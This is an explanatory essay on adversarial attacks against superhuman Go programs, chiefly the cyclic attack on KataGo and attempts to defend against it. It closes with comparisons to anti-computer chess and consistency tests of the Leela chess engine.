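Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They argued that if an attack worked even on KataGo, many other systems were probably vulnerable too. Training the network they attacked had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres.

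Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a method they call victim-play, in which it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. In self-play, a program learns from both sides' turns, but the adversary was meant to exploit KataGo and had no reason to imitate its moves. The adversary's network was small and started with random weights. It needed about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position.

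The adversary also needed a different kind of search. An ordinary tree search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which works in self-play because both players are the same program. An adversary that did this would model KataGo as a copy of itself. On the adversary's turns, Wang and colleagues' Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search (A-MCTS) works like an ordinary tree search with the adversary's network. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network assigns in that position.

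The adversary's search predicts how KataGo would play without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation for each of the adversary's moves by the number of visits KataGo uses per move. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, that would be about 4,000 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly used the less accurate variant, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

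A player with random weights would lose every game to the full KataGo, and so might learn as little as the attacker in chess did. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against a series of increasingly strong victims, which was possible because KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network. For their main attack, the adversary started against an early, small network without search and moved on whenever it was winning more than half its games. After 11 versions of the network, it played the last one again with search, first at 2 visits, then 4, 8 and eventually 131,072. In this stage it moved on only when it was winning more than 75% of its games.

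### The pass attack

The first successful adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. Then it passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game. The scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

This adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. Over another 250 games, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86 points, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134. KataGo passed in 247 of these games and lost them all, and it won the other three.

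A small amount of search was enough for KataGo to defeat the attack. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when it used the compute-intensive search that models KataGo exactly. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

Some Go players objected that the attack exploited a scoring convention and revealed no weakness in KataGo's play. Lan and colleagues made the same criticism, saying that the adversary still loses when games are judged realistically, because human players would remove its dead stones. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than any others, and that they had switched off the optional features that make it play more like a human. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it had been set to follow. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add that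 KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so the attack fails under human rules largely by luck.

The reply is partly right, but the objection still has some force. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that only a few per cent of its training games used these rules, or up to 20% counting close variants. The weakness also disappears when both players agree which stones are dead, or when the program searches 32 positions, so it is weak evidence about the skill people mean when they call KataGo superhuman.

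Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside territory that was already completely safe. The patched program was about as strong as the original, and the pass attack lost all 1,000 games against it. But the patch added a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass, which the patch prevented. Another adversary learned to create these standoffs. This attack failed against the unpatched program.

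### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack doesn't depend on passing or on how the players count dead stones.

In one game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White. White opened so badly that Black's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began to form a small group in one quarter of the board that any player would call dead. Black surrounded this group with a connected ring of stones. From move 74, White spent more than 100 moves building a wall around the ring. Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. It didn't, and White captured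 the ring and won.

The adversary trained on the patched program, but the attack also worked on the original:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in all these games, whereas 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, since there were only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

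Training the adversary took 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, did nearly as well, winning 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. After 4.7%, the adversary was winning 65%. If beating a system took about as much computation as building its equal, the adversary would have needed close to 100%. These computation figures leave out some help that Wang and colleagues had from KataGo's public code, its published old versions and unlimited queries to its network.

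The cyclic adversary was still a weak player. It was ranked 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, based on more than 2,300 games against the public, and the novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and 65.5 playing White. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary.

The evidence that KataGo is stronger than professionals is indirect. It comes from a chain of match results that starts with ELF OpenGo winning all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. In its games against people, the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the adversary often does badly even against other versions of KataGo.

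### What goes wrong inside the program

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

Wu has suggested that the network rates rings as extremely safe because it counts their liberties several times. The network estimates a group's safety partly from its liberties, and information about them spreads from point to point along the group. In a ring, that information could travel all the way round and be counted again. The network had little chance to correct this error in self-play, because rings are rare in normal games.

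Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which were moved or recoloured to break the ring. The change did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, so a sound network should have treated both positions alike.

Each layer of the network produces 256 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed sharply across the whole board between the paired positions, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken in both positions. The same channels also stood out in a comparison with a later KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

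This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues say that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. The later KataGo begins to differ markedly from the original around layer 21, and the analysis covers only a handful of positions.

### Attacks on other programs, and by people

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues expected both programs to be superhuman at the settings used. These win rates are low for an attack, but an ordinary player of the adversary's strength would have no realistic chance of winning a game.

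People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team that was then the highest-ranked program on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed before play begins. A professional given nine would beat any opponent almost every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

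Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. These programs share the weakness, so attackers may not need access to the system they want to beat if they can practise on a similar one. The attack is a general plan that a person can adapt as the game develops, unlike the imperceptible changes that fool image classifiers.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that the AlphaZero approach is "intrinsically vulnerable". But these programs learn in similar ways and have similar network designs, so their shared weakness doesn't by itself show which similarity is responsible.

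### How much search helps

Users can make KataGo stronger just by allowing it more visits, which is unusual among the systems in this debate. Comparing its losses at different settings is therefore a direct test of whether greater capability makes it more robust.

The adversary's falling win rate suggests that it does, but other explanations are possible. The adversary's search assumes a victim that does not search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A KataGo that searches more might also build fewer rings for unrelated reasons. To rule these out, Pelrine took 10 games that KataGo had lost and picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had made a mistake in all 10 positions with 1,600 visits, and the team had it search them for longer.

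| Visits | Positions in which KataGo found a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Longer search thus helps KataGo judge the danger more accurately. The network rates the ring as safe until the capture is nearly complete, so the search has to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. It can do so when the capture is only a few moves away.

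The adversary learned to set longer traps when it trained against victims that searched more. In 25 games won by a version whose victims had used at most 256 visits, the shortest route from KataGo's last chance to avoid losing to the capture averaged 6.4 moves. In 25 games won by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits, it averaged 8.4. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so looking two moves further ahead can require much more search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and let it search each with 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

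Search therefore made KataGo more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a partial defence. Unlimited search would make KataGo unbeatable, but computers are nowhere near fast enough. An adversary can respond to more search by setting deeper traps, as the cyclic adversary did with no more than 600 visits of its own.

### What one game can show

One counterexample disproves the claim that superhuman skill always brings robustness, but it can't show whether the two usually rise together. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo as a hard case but concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The large board may be one reason, since it leaves room for a trap that takes more than 100 moves to build, and the cyclic attack wins only on boards of at least 12 × 12. Another may be that judging a ring requires keeping track of stones that are far apart, which many tasks do not require.

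The evidence from KataGo's own history is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested crude scripted attacks against versions of KataGo playing without search. One script, which plays random moves around the edge of the board, won every game against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but at most 45% of games against the final version. Ordinary training therefore made KataGo harder to beat with the crudest attacks.

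But as the adversary learned to beat strong versions of KataGo, it won less often against a much weaker early version. The team's expert thinks the early version didn't recognise the traps either, but made so many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, that some happened to save its stones. A stronger program doesn't waste moves like this, which helps it against ordinary opponents but leaves it exposed to the adversary.

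Wu had removed other weaknesses by hand long before the attack. Go programs often misjudge ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board, even when they search thousands of positions per move. Wu gave KataGo a separate routine for working out ladders and added complicated openings to its training. These fixes worked, but each required somebody to know about the weakness first. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, after the researchers had shown that an attacker could produce them at will. Variants of the attack still succeed, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

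The results also raised the question of whether KataGo should still be called superhuman. Lee Sedol had described Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated", which is no longer true. Gleave and colleagues still use the word "superhuman", because a program can surpass top professionals in common situations and do worse than an amateur in others. This fits the usual use of the word, which refers to normal conditions of play. Lan and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that a Go program should find a decent move in any position, as people can. KataGo doesn't meet that standard, because it plays worse than an average club player in some positions.

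The comparison with professionals is not entirely fair to KataGo, because nobody has trained an adversary on a million games against one professional who cannot learn. Such an adversary might well find a weakness. But a professional who lost a large ring of stones would watch for it in the next game, while a fixed version of KataGo can lose the same way every time. KataGo's claimed superiority also depends on professionals playing ordinary Go, since one who learned the cyclic attack could presumably beat it as regularly as Pelrine did.

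## Attempts to make Go programs robust

To repair KataGo, Wu used a method he already relied on for difficult openings, which was to start some self-play games from prepared positions instead of an empty board. He prepared positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, and from mid-December 2022 KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from them. When its search found the capture of the ring, or a move that prevented it, the result could correct the network's estimate for similar positions. Players online then found other forms of the attack, and Wu added those too, until a few tenths of one per cent of the games started this way.

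Wang and colleagues tested the repair on a network from May 2023. Their original adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 when it used one. They then trained the adversary further against repaired networks, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor, about half the computing time of its original training. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

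So the repair had stopped one attacker and made the next one less successful. Wang and colleagues noted that the attacker now needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate. They thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then tested later versions of Wu's repair and two defences of their own.

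### Three standards for a robust Go program

Tseng and colleagues judged the defended programs by three standards, one of which concerns blunders. A program fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its moves without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game chooses which moves to hand over, because nobody could otherwise know when to step in. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky escapes, such as when a beginner's needless move happens to spoil an adversary's plan.

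Another standard is how much compute it takes to train a successful attacker. The last, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is how efficiently a program can overcome a weakness by searching more. A program fails this standard if extra search helps it much less against an adversary than against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### Training on prepared positions

By December 2023, KataGo had trained 3.3 times as much on prepared cyclic positions as the network that Wang and colleagues retested. This December 2023 version was superhuman with about 64 or more visits per move. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against it from different starting points, and the two found different weaknesses.

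One adversary started from an early version of the original, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. It learned the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid to prevent endless repetition. By then, the adversary has arranged the stones so that one of its dead groups comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves illegal under this rule, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

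The other attacker started from the retrained cyclic adversary of 2023. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, again by capturing rings. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training left fewer ways to beat it, which pushed the attacker towards a narrower strategy.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The gift attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary against the new network for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 GPU, and it learned to win with a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they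 stopped training.

Those 293 GPU-days are less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The attacker built on 3,378 GPU-days of earlier training, but KataGo had also received 4.7 times as much training on cyclic positions as in May 2023. Tseng and colleagues don't think the newer network was easier to exploit. They guess that the previous cyclic attacker had settled by chance on a strategy that was hard to improve and had followed a slower training schedule.

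### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method needs somebody to prepare positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and gave attacks a much larger share of the training. They started with the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that attacker.
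2. Train the attacker against a fixed copy of the new victim, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its allotted computation.

The 18% share of adversarial games was a compromise. In trial runs, a larger share often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, and a smaller one slowed its progress against the attacker. Even at 18%, the defence reduced KataGo's capability. The final victim was 107 rating points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and lost to it in 66% of games. It remained clearly superhuman, so the drop in strength mattered little in practice.

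Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and it also usually beat all the earlier attackers. Few victims ever reached 100%, although the attackers were weak players. The attacker from the ninth round, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Over the nine rounds, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring, and above all the stones inside it. One attacker built a very large group inside the ring, and later attackers built a small one. These variations are minor to a person. In every case the defender can capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knows how to beat one version almost certainly knows how to beat them all. The victim programs, however, had to learn each variation separately.

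A real attacker would not have access to all the intermediate victims, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker against only the final one. It used less than 5% of the victim's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The attacker exploited a normally sound technique. Two pairs of stones with a gap between them count as connected, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can still join the pairs. The attacker got the victim to build a ring with several such connections and then threatened to cut one. The victim joined the pairs, which filled the ring's last liberty and lost the whole group. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the attacker's many exposed stones.

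At 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of games. A second fresh attacker, which started from the fully trained original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The defence worked well against both attackers when the victim searched more, but stronger attackers may have been possible. Training an attacker is unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The final victim also still lost often to the ninth-round attacker at 65,536 visits.

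Search helped the attackers win the low-visit games, but their advantage in search was not the main reason they won. They had used 600 visits per move against the victims' 512, so Tseng and colleagues reran the games with less search for the two fresh attackers and the gift attacker. These attackers still won between 13% and 29% of games with no search at all, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

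### Replacing the convolutional network

The remaining defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, to test one explanation for the weakness. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones may need many layers to arrive, and the network might learn a rule for judging groups that works only locally. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. If local processing were the cause, a transformer should not share the weakness.

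Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on its own self-play games for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than a convolutional KataGo with the same computation per move. But they estimated that at 65,536 visits its rating was 3,974, slightly above the highest any person had reached. In a somewhat weaker setup, the transformer won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help, and found this the easiest of the attacks he repeated by hand.

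Tseng and colleagues tested successive versions of the transformer, and of a small convolutional network trained for comparison, against the original adversary. Both networks generally became more likely to lose to it as training made them stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust than a convolutional network of the same strength. The adversary had learned to beat strong versions of KataGo, so its strategy may simply work better against strong players than weak ones.

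*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a more successful change of architecture. It also found that putting standard vision transformers into this kind of program did not help, and it proposed a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The paper reports that the mixed network won 60.9% of its ordinary 19 × 19 games against a set of KataGo models, compared with 53.6% before, and that an adversary's success rate against it fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. Here one change improved both capability and robustness. But Tseng and colleagues describe the robustness test as one on cyclic positions from the original attack, so it was a test against a fixed attack, which KataGo's own repairs also passed.

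### What attack and defence cost

The table gives training computation in GPU-days. Each attacker's total includes the training of the earlier attackers it started from. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original KataGo network took 21,681 GPU-days to train, more than Wang and colleagues estimated. By their figure, the first cyclic attack used 10% of the victim's training computation instead of 14%.

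| Victim (training) | Attack | Attacker's training, and share of victim's | Attacker's win rate at the victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence (21,681) | Original cyclic | 2,223 (10%) | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo May 2023, prepared positions (25,888) | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 (13%) | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo December 2023, prepared positions (33,482) | Gift | 1,865 (6%) | 91% at 512 |
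| The same | Retrained cyclic | 4,476 (13%) | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo May 2024, more prepared positions (41,511) | Larger ring | 3,671 (9%) | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds (28,296, including the attackers used) | Ninth-round attacker | 7,337 (26%) | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| The same | Fresh, false connections | 1,401 (5%) | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| The same | Fresh, from the original adversary | 2,434 (9%) | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
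| Transformer (563) | Retrained cyclic | 2,632 (467%) | 78% at 65,536 |

The transformer's figure of 467% is high because the transformer had so little training. Retraining the adversary against it took 409 GPU-days, still 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. This attack used the most compute in the table relative to its target's training, but much less in absolute terms than most of the others.

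These results can be read as hopeful, because defending took less compute than attacking. In the nine-round experiment, training the program to stop a known attacker took 8 to 85 GPU-days, while training the next attacker took 238 to 1,195. In total, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. The defended programs also lost less often at high visits than the original KataGo. If the number of distinct attacks is limited, a defender could in principle learn to stop them all.

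Tseng and colleagues think instead that the balance favours attackers, because their method found a successful attack on every defended program. A defender who wants to find weaknesses first has to spend resources on attacks as well as defences. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, which everyone involved already knew about. If nine rounds of training don't teach a network the general idea behind an attack, it is hard to know how many would.

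I find the second reading more convincing for KataGo as it stood in 2024. Training on attacks did increase the effort needed to beat it, but that effort did not rise steadily. At 4,096 visits, the latest network in the table lost to cyclic attacks more often than its two predecessors. The hopeful reading could still prove right if someone found a much more efficient way to generate attacks.

The defences did worse by the other two standards. All of the programs made blunders that an amateur would avoid. Extra search also helped them less against the strongest attackers than against a copy of themselves. By an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling a network's speed adds around 150 to 250 rating points in ordinary play, so sixteen times as much search, or four doublings, should add at least 600. That should cut an ordinary opponent's win rate from 59% to below 5%, but the ninth-round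 attacker's fell only to 42%. The comparison is rough, because each doubling probably adds less at very high visit counts.

Pelrine's attempts to repeat the attacks help explain why search defends against some of them but not others. He could carry out the gift attack when KataGo used one visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. For the gift attack to work, KataGo must rate the gift highly without searching the few moves further that would reveal the danger, and this is harder to arrange when it searches more. In the cyclic attack, the attacker can counter more search by lengthening the trap.

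He needed more than 20 attempts to repeat the narrow cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, and succeeded at 512 visits. But he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. The prepared positions had therefore made KataGo resistant to some rings, but a strong amateur could still beat it with others.

### Why the weakness persists

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, reports Wu's theory that KataGo's way of counting liberties works for groups shaped like a tree but fails for groups that form loops. Wu also suggested that convolutional networks might be prone to learning such a method. The transformer's losses show that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. They don't show whether some networks learn the faulty method more readily than others, but the mixed network's results suggest that some may.

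The transformer's small number of layers is unlikely to explain its failure, although a much deeper network might behave differently. If it had been too shallow to follow a large ring, it should have done better on small boards, where a ring spans fewer points. Tseng and colleagues found that it was still highly vulnerable on a 13 × 13 board. They also built an 11 × 11 position in which Black was winning but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for White in the original position was only 6.5%.

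Self-play is the main remaining candidate, because all the affected programs probably learned from it and rings rarely arise in it. The transformer's loss to a professional adds some indirect evidence. The professional chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed until Wu added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues didn't use those positions, so their transformer, like early KataGo, learned only from self-play games. It seems to have developed the same weakness despite its different architecture.

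But a shortage of suitable games can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, the victim played a cyclic attacker in 18% of its games and still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation. People learn such a rule from one explanation. Tseng and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally, since these networks did not form the concept of a ring despite training on many games in which a ring decided the result.

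Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the victim had already learned to judge groups before it played the attackers. Its adversarial training took only 282 GPU-days, about 1% of its original training, and used a learning rate a tenth of KataGo's default, so each batch of games changed the network less. This may have been enough for the network to memorise particular shapes, but not to replace a method of judging groups that worked in almost every ordinary game. A program trained against varied attackers from the beginning might learn a different method.

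Results on small boards give some support to the idea that capability brings robustness when play is close to perfect. Wu considers 8 × 8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo finds most of the best opening lines. None of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won with its characteristic strategy on a board smaller than 11 × 11. They still won some games on the two smallest boards, 7 × 7 and 8 × 8, but apparently by playing ordinary Go in positions where the scoring favoured Black. On a full-size board, KataGo plays much better than people but is still far from perfect.

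### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that robust programs need attacks that cover more of the possible variations, and training from which a network learns the general idea. They first propose reducing the computation needed to find attacks, since training attackers used most of the computation in the nine rounds. One way is to drop the requirement that every attack be a complete, legal game. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs the numbers inside the network directly and trains the network to cope with the disturbance. This could expose the network to many more kinds of failure for the same computation, but such disturbances may not resemble anything an opponent could bring about on a board.

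A second proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium. The population might include players that build rings, which might correct the mistake during training. Tseng and colleagues did not test this in Go, and training a population takes more compute.

They also suggest dropping the assumption that the victim stays fixed. If a program updated itself after defeats, or while an attacker was still practising against it, the attacker could be left without a fixed target. The nine rounds show that updating against a known attacker can be quick and take little compute. But the attacker would still win the first games, which may be acceptable in Go but not in a system where one failure does serious harm. The defender would also get no warning if the attacker practised on a private copy.

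### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has grown stronger since these experiments. Its update log lists a larger 28-block network in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack that series because adapting their code would have taken a lot of engineering work. In March and April 2026, the log lists two strong networks by an outside contributor, with support from the company ZhiziGo. The first was trained mostly on KataGo's public data, which has included games from prepared cyclic positions since December 2022.

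KataGo's software has also changed. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, fixed bugs, and in August KaTrain, a program for playing and studying with KataGo, adopted version 1.18.1. *Transformers are here*, an undated note by AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, says they give significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than comparable convolutional networks, so transformers now seem to offer a gain in capability that they did not offer in 2024.

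It is unknown whether the new networks are also more robust. There is no known published test of the cyclic attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024. Wu is last known to have addressed the problem in February 2024, when he added new attack positions, and KataGo's update log, which runs to April 2026, does not mention cyclic groups. The log's strength ratings don't measure robustness, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which is trained to exploit a particular opponent.

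The older networks also remain in use. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, has them play against KataGo version 1.18.2 with an 18-block network of the same design as those Tseng and colleagues beat in 2024. The benchmark does not test the cyclic attack. Retesting the attack on the new transformers would be more informative than retesting it on another 18-block network. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was small and had little training, so a retest would show whether the cyclic weakness survives in a transformer stronger than the convolutional networks it replaces.

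## Chess, poker and other games where programs surpass people

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so evidence from other games matters. Chess is the closest comparison. Programs surpassed people in chess earlier than in Go, and players spent many years looking for ways to trick the programs.

### Anti-computer chess

Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For about ten years after that, grandmasters could still win games against strong chess programs, or engines, by steering towards positions that engines handled badly. An engine looked ahead a limited number of moves and scored the resulting positions by a formula. If an opponent's plan took longer than that to work, the engine did nothing to stop it. Players therefore avoided tactical fights and built up small, lasting advantages. Vladimir Kramnik won two games this way against Deep Fritz in October 2002, in a match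 that ended 4–4. He lost another game after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which led to the kind of position that engines defended best.

Blocked positions were especially useful to people playing against engines. When the pawns lock together across the board, the other pieces can't get through, and a deep search finds little that a shallow one would miss. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a three-minute game that lasted 271 moves. According to Copeland in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. This put Rybka ahead on material, but rooks are worth little in a blocked position. A chess game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka avoided the draw by pushing a pawn. This was a serious error, and Nakamura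 eventually broke through. Copeland recalls that masters who played engines online found such strategies by trial and error, while the engine repeated the same mistakes game after game.

Wins like this became rare as engines improved. The last major match between a person and an engine was in 2006, when Kramnik lost. Naroditsky writes in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a short match against Stockfish or Houdini on decent hardware. The most recent human success mentioned in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) is Nakamura's draw against an engine called Mittens.

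This history supports the view that capability brings robustness. The attackers were strong human players throughout, and they stopped winning as engines got better at ordinary chess. But developers may also have worked on blocked positions specifically, so general strength may not be the only cause. Unaided people are also a weak test of robustness, since they had played against superhuman Go programs for years before a trained adversary found the cyclic attack and people copied it.

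Engines still badly misevaluate some positions. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces holds a zone that the opponent can't enter, which draws a game that the piece count suggests it should lose. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play, built a fortress against Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as 7 points in its own favor. Its evaluation stayed above 3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. The error was about as large as KataGo's when it misevaluates a ring, but it only kept Stockfish from winning, and the game was drawn.

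### Testing an engine without knowing the right move

People can't check most of a superhuman engine's evaluations, because they don't know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid this problem by comparing pairs of evaluations that ought to agree. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong. The chess tests use four rules:

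- Mirroring a position, so that White gets Black's arrangement and Black gets White's, should not change the evaluation for the side to move.
- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either.
- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- The evaluation should stay about the same when the engine's own recommended move is played.

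Fluri and colleagues ran Leela with 400 search nodes per position, enough for superhuman play. Nodes are roughly what KataGo's users call visits. Leela's evaluations range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. The researchers randomly generated the positions without pawns and took the rest from games between masters.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
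|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large disagreements are rare, but they still occur in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one of them, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and 0% afterwards.

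More search made Leela more consistent. With a single node, which amounts to no search, 3.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. With 100 nodes the share was 0.07%, and with 3,200 it was below 0.01%. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes takes eight times the computation but reduces failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a disagreement counts as a failure.

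Random testing also understated the problem. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for boards that Leela evaluated differently when rotated 180 degrees. The algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest disagreements. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of random boards produced a disagreement above 0.75. Three runs of the genetic algorithm raised this to between 0.08% and 0.2%.

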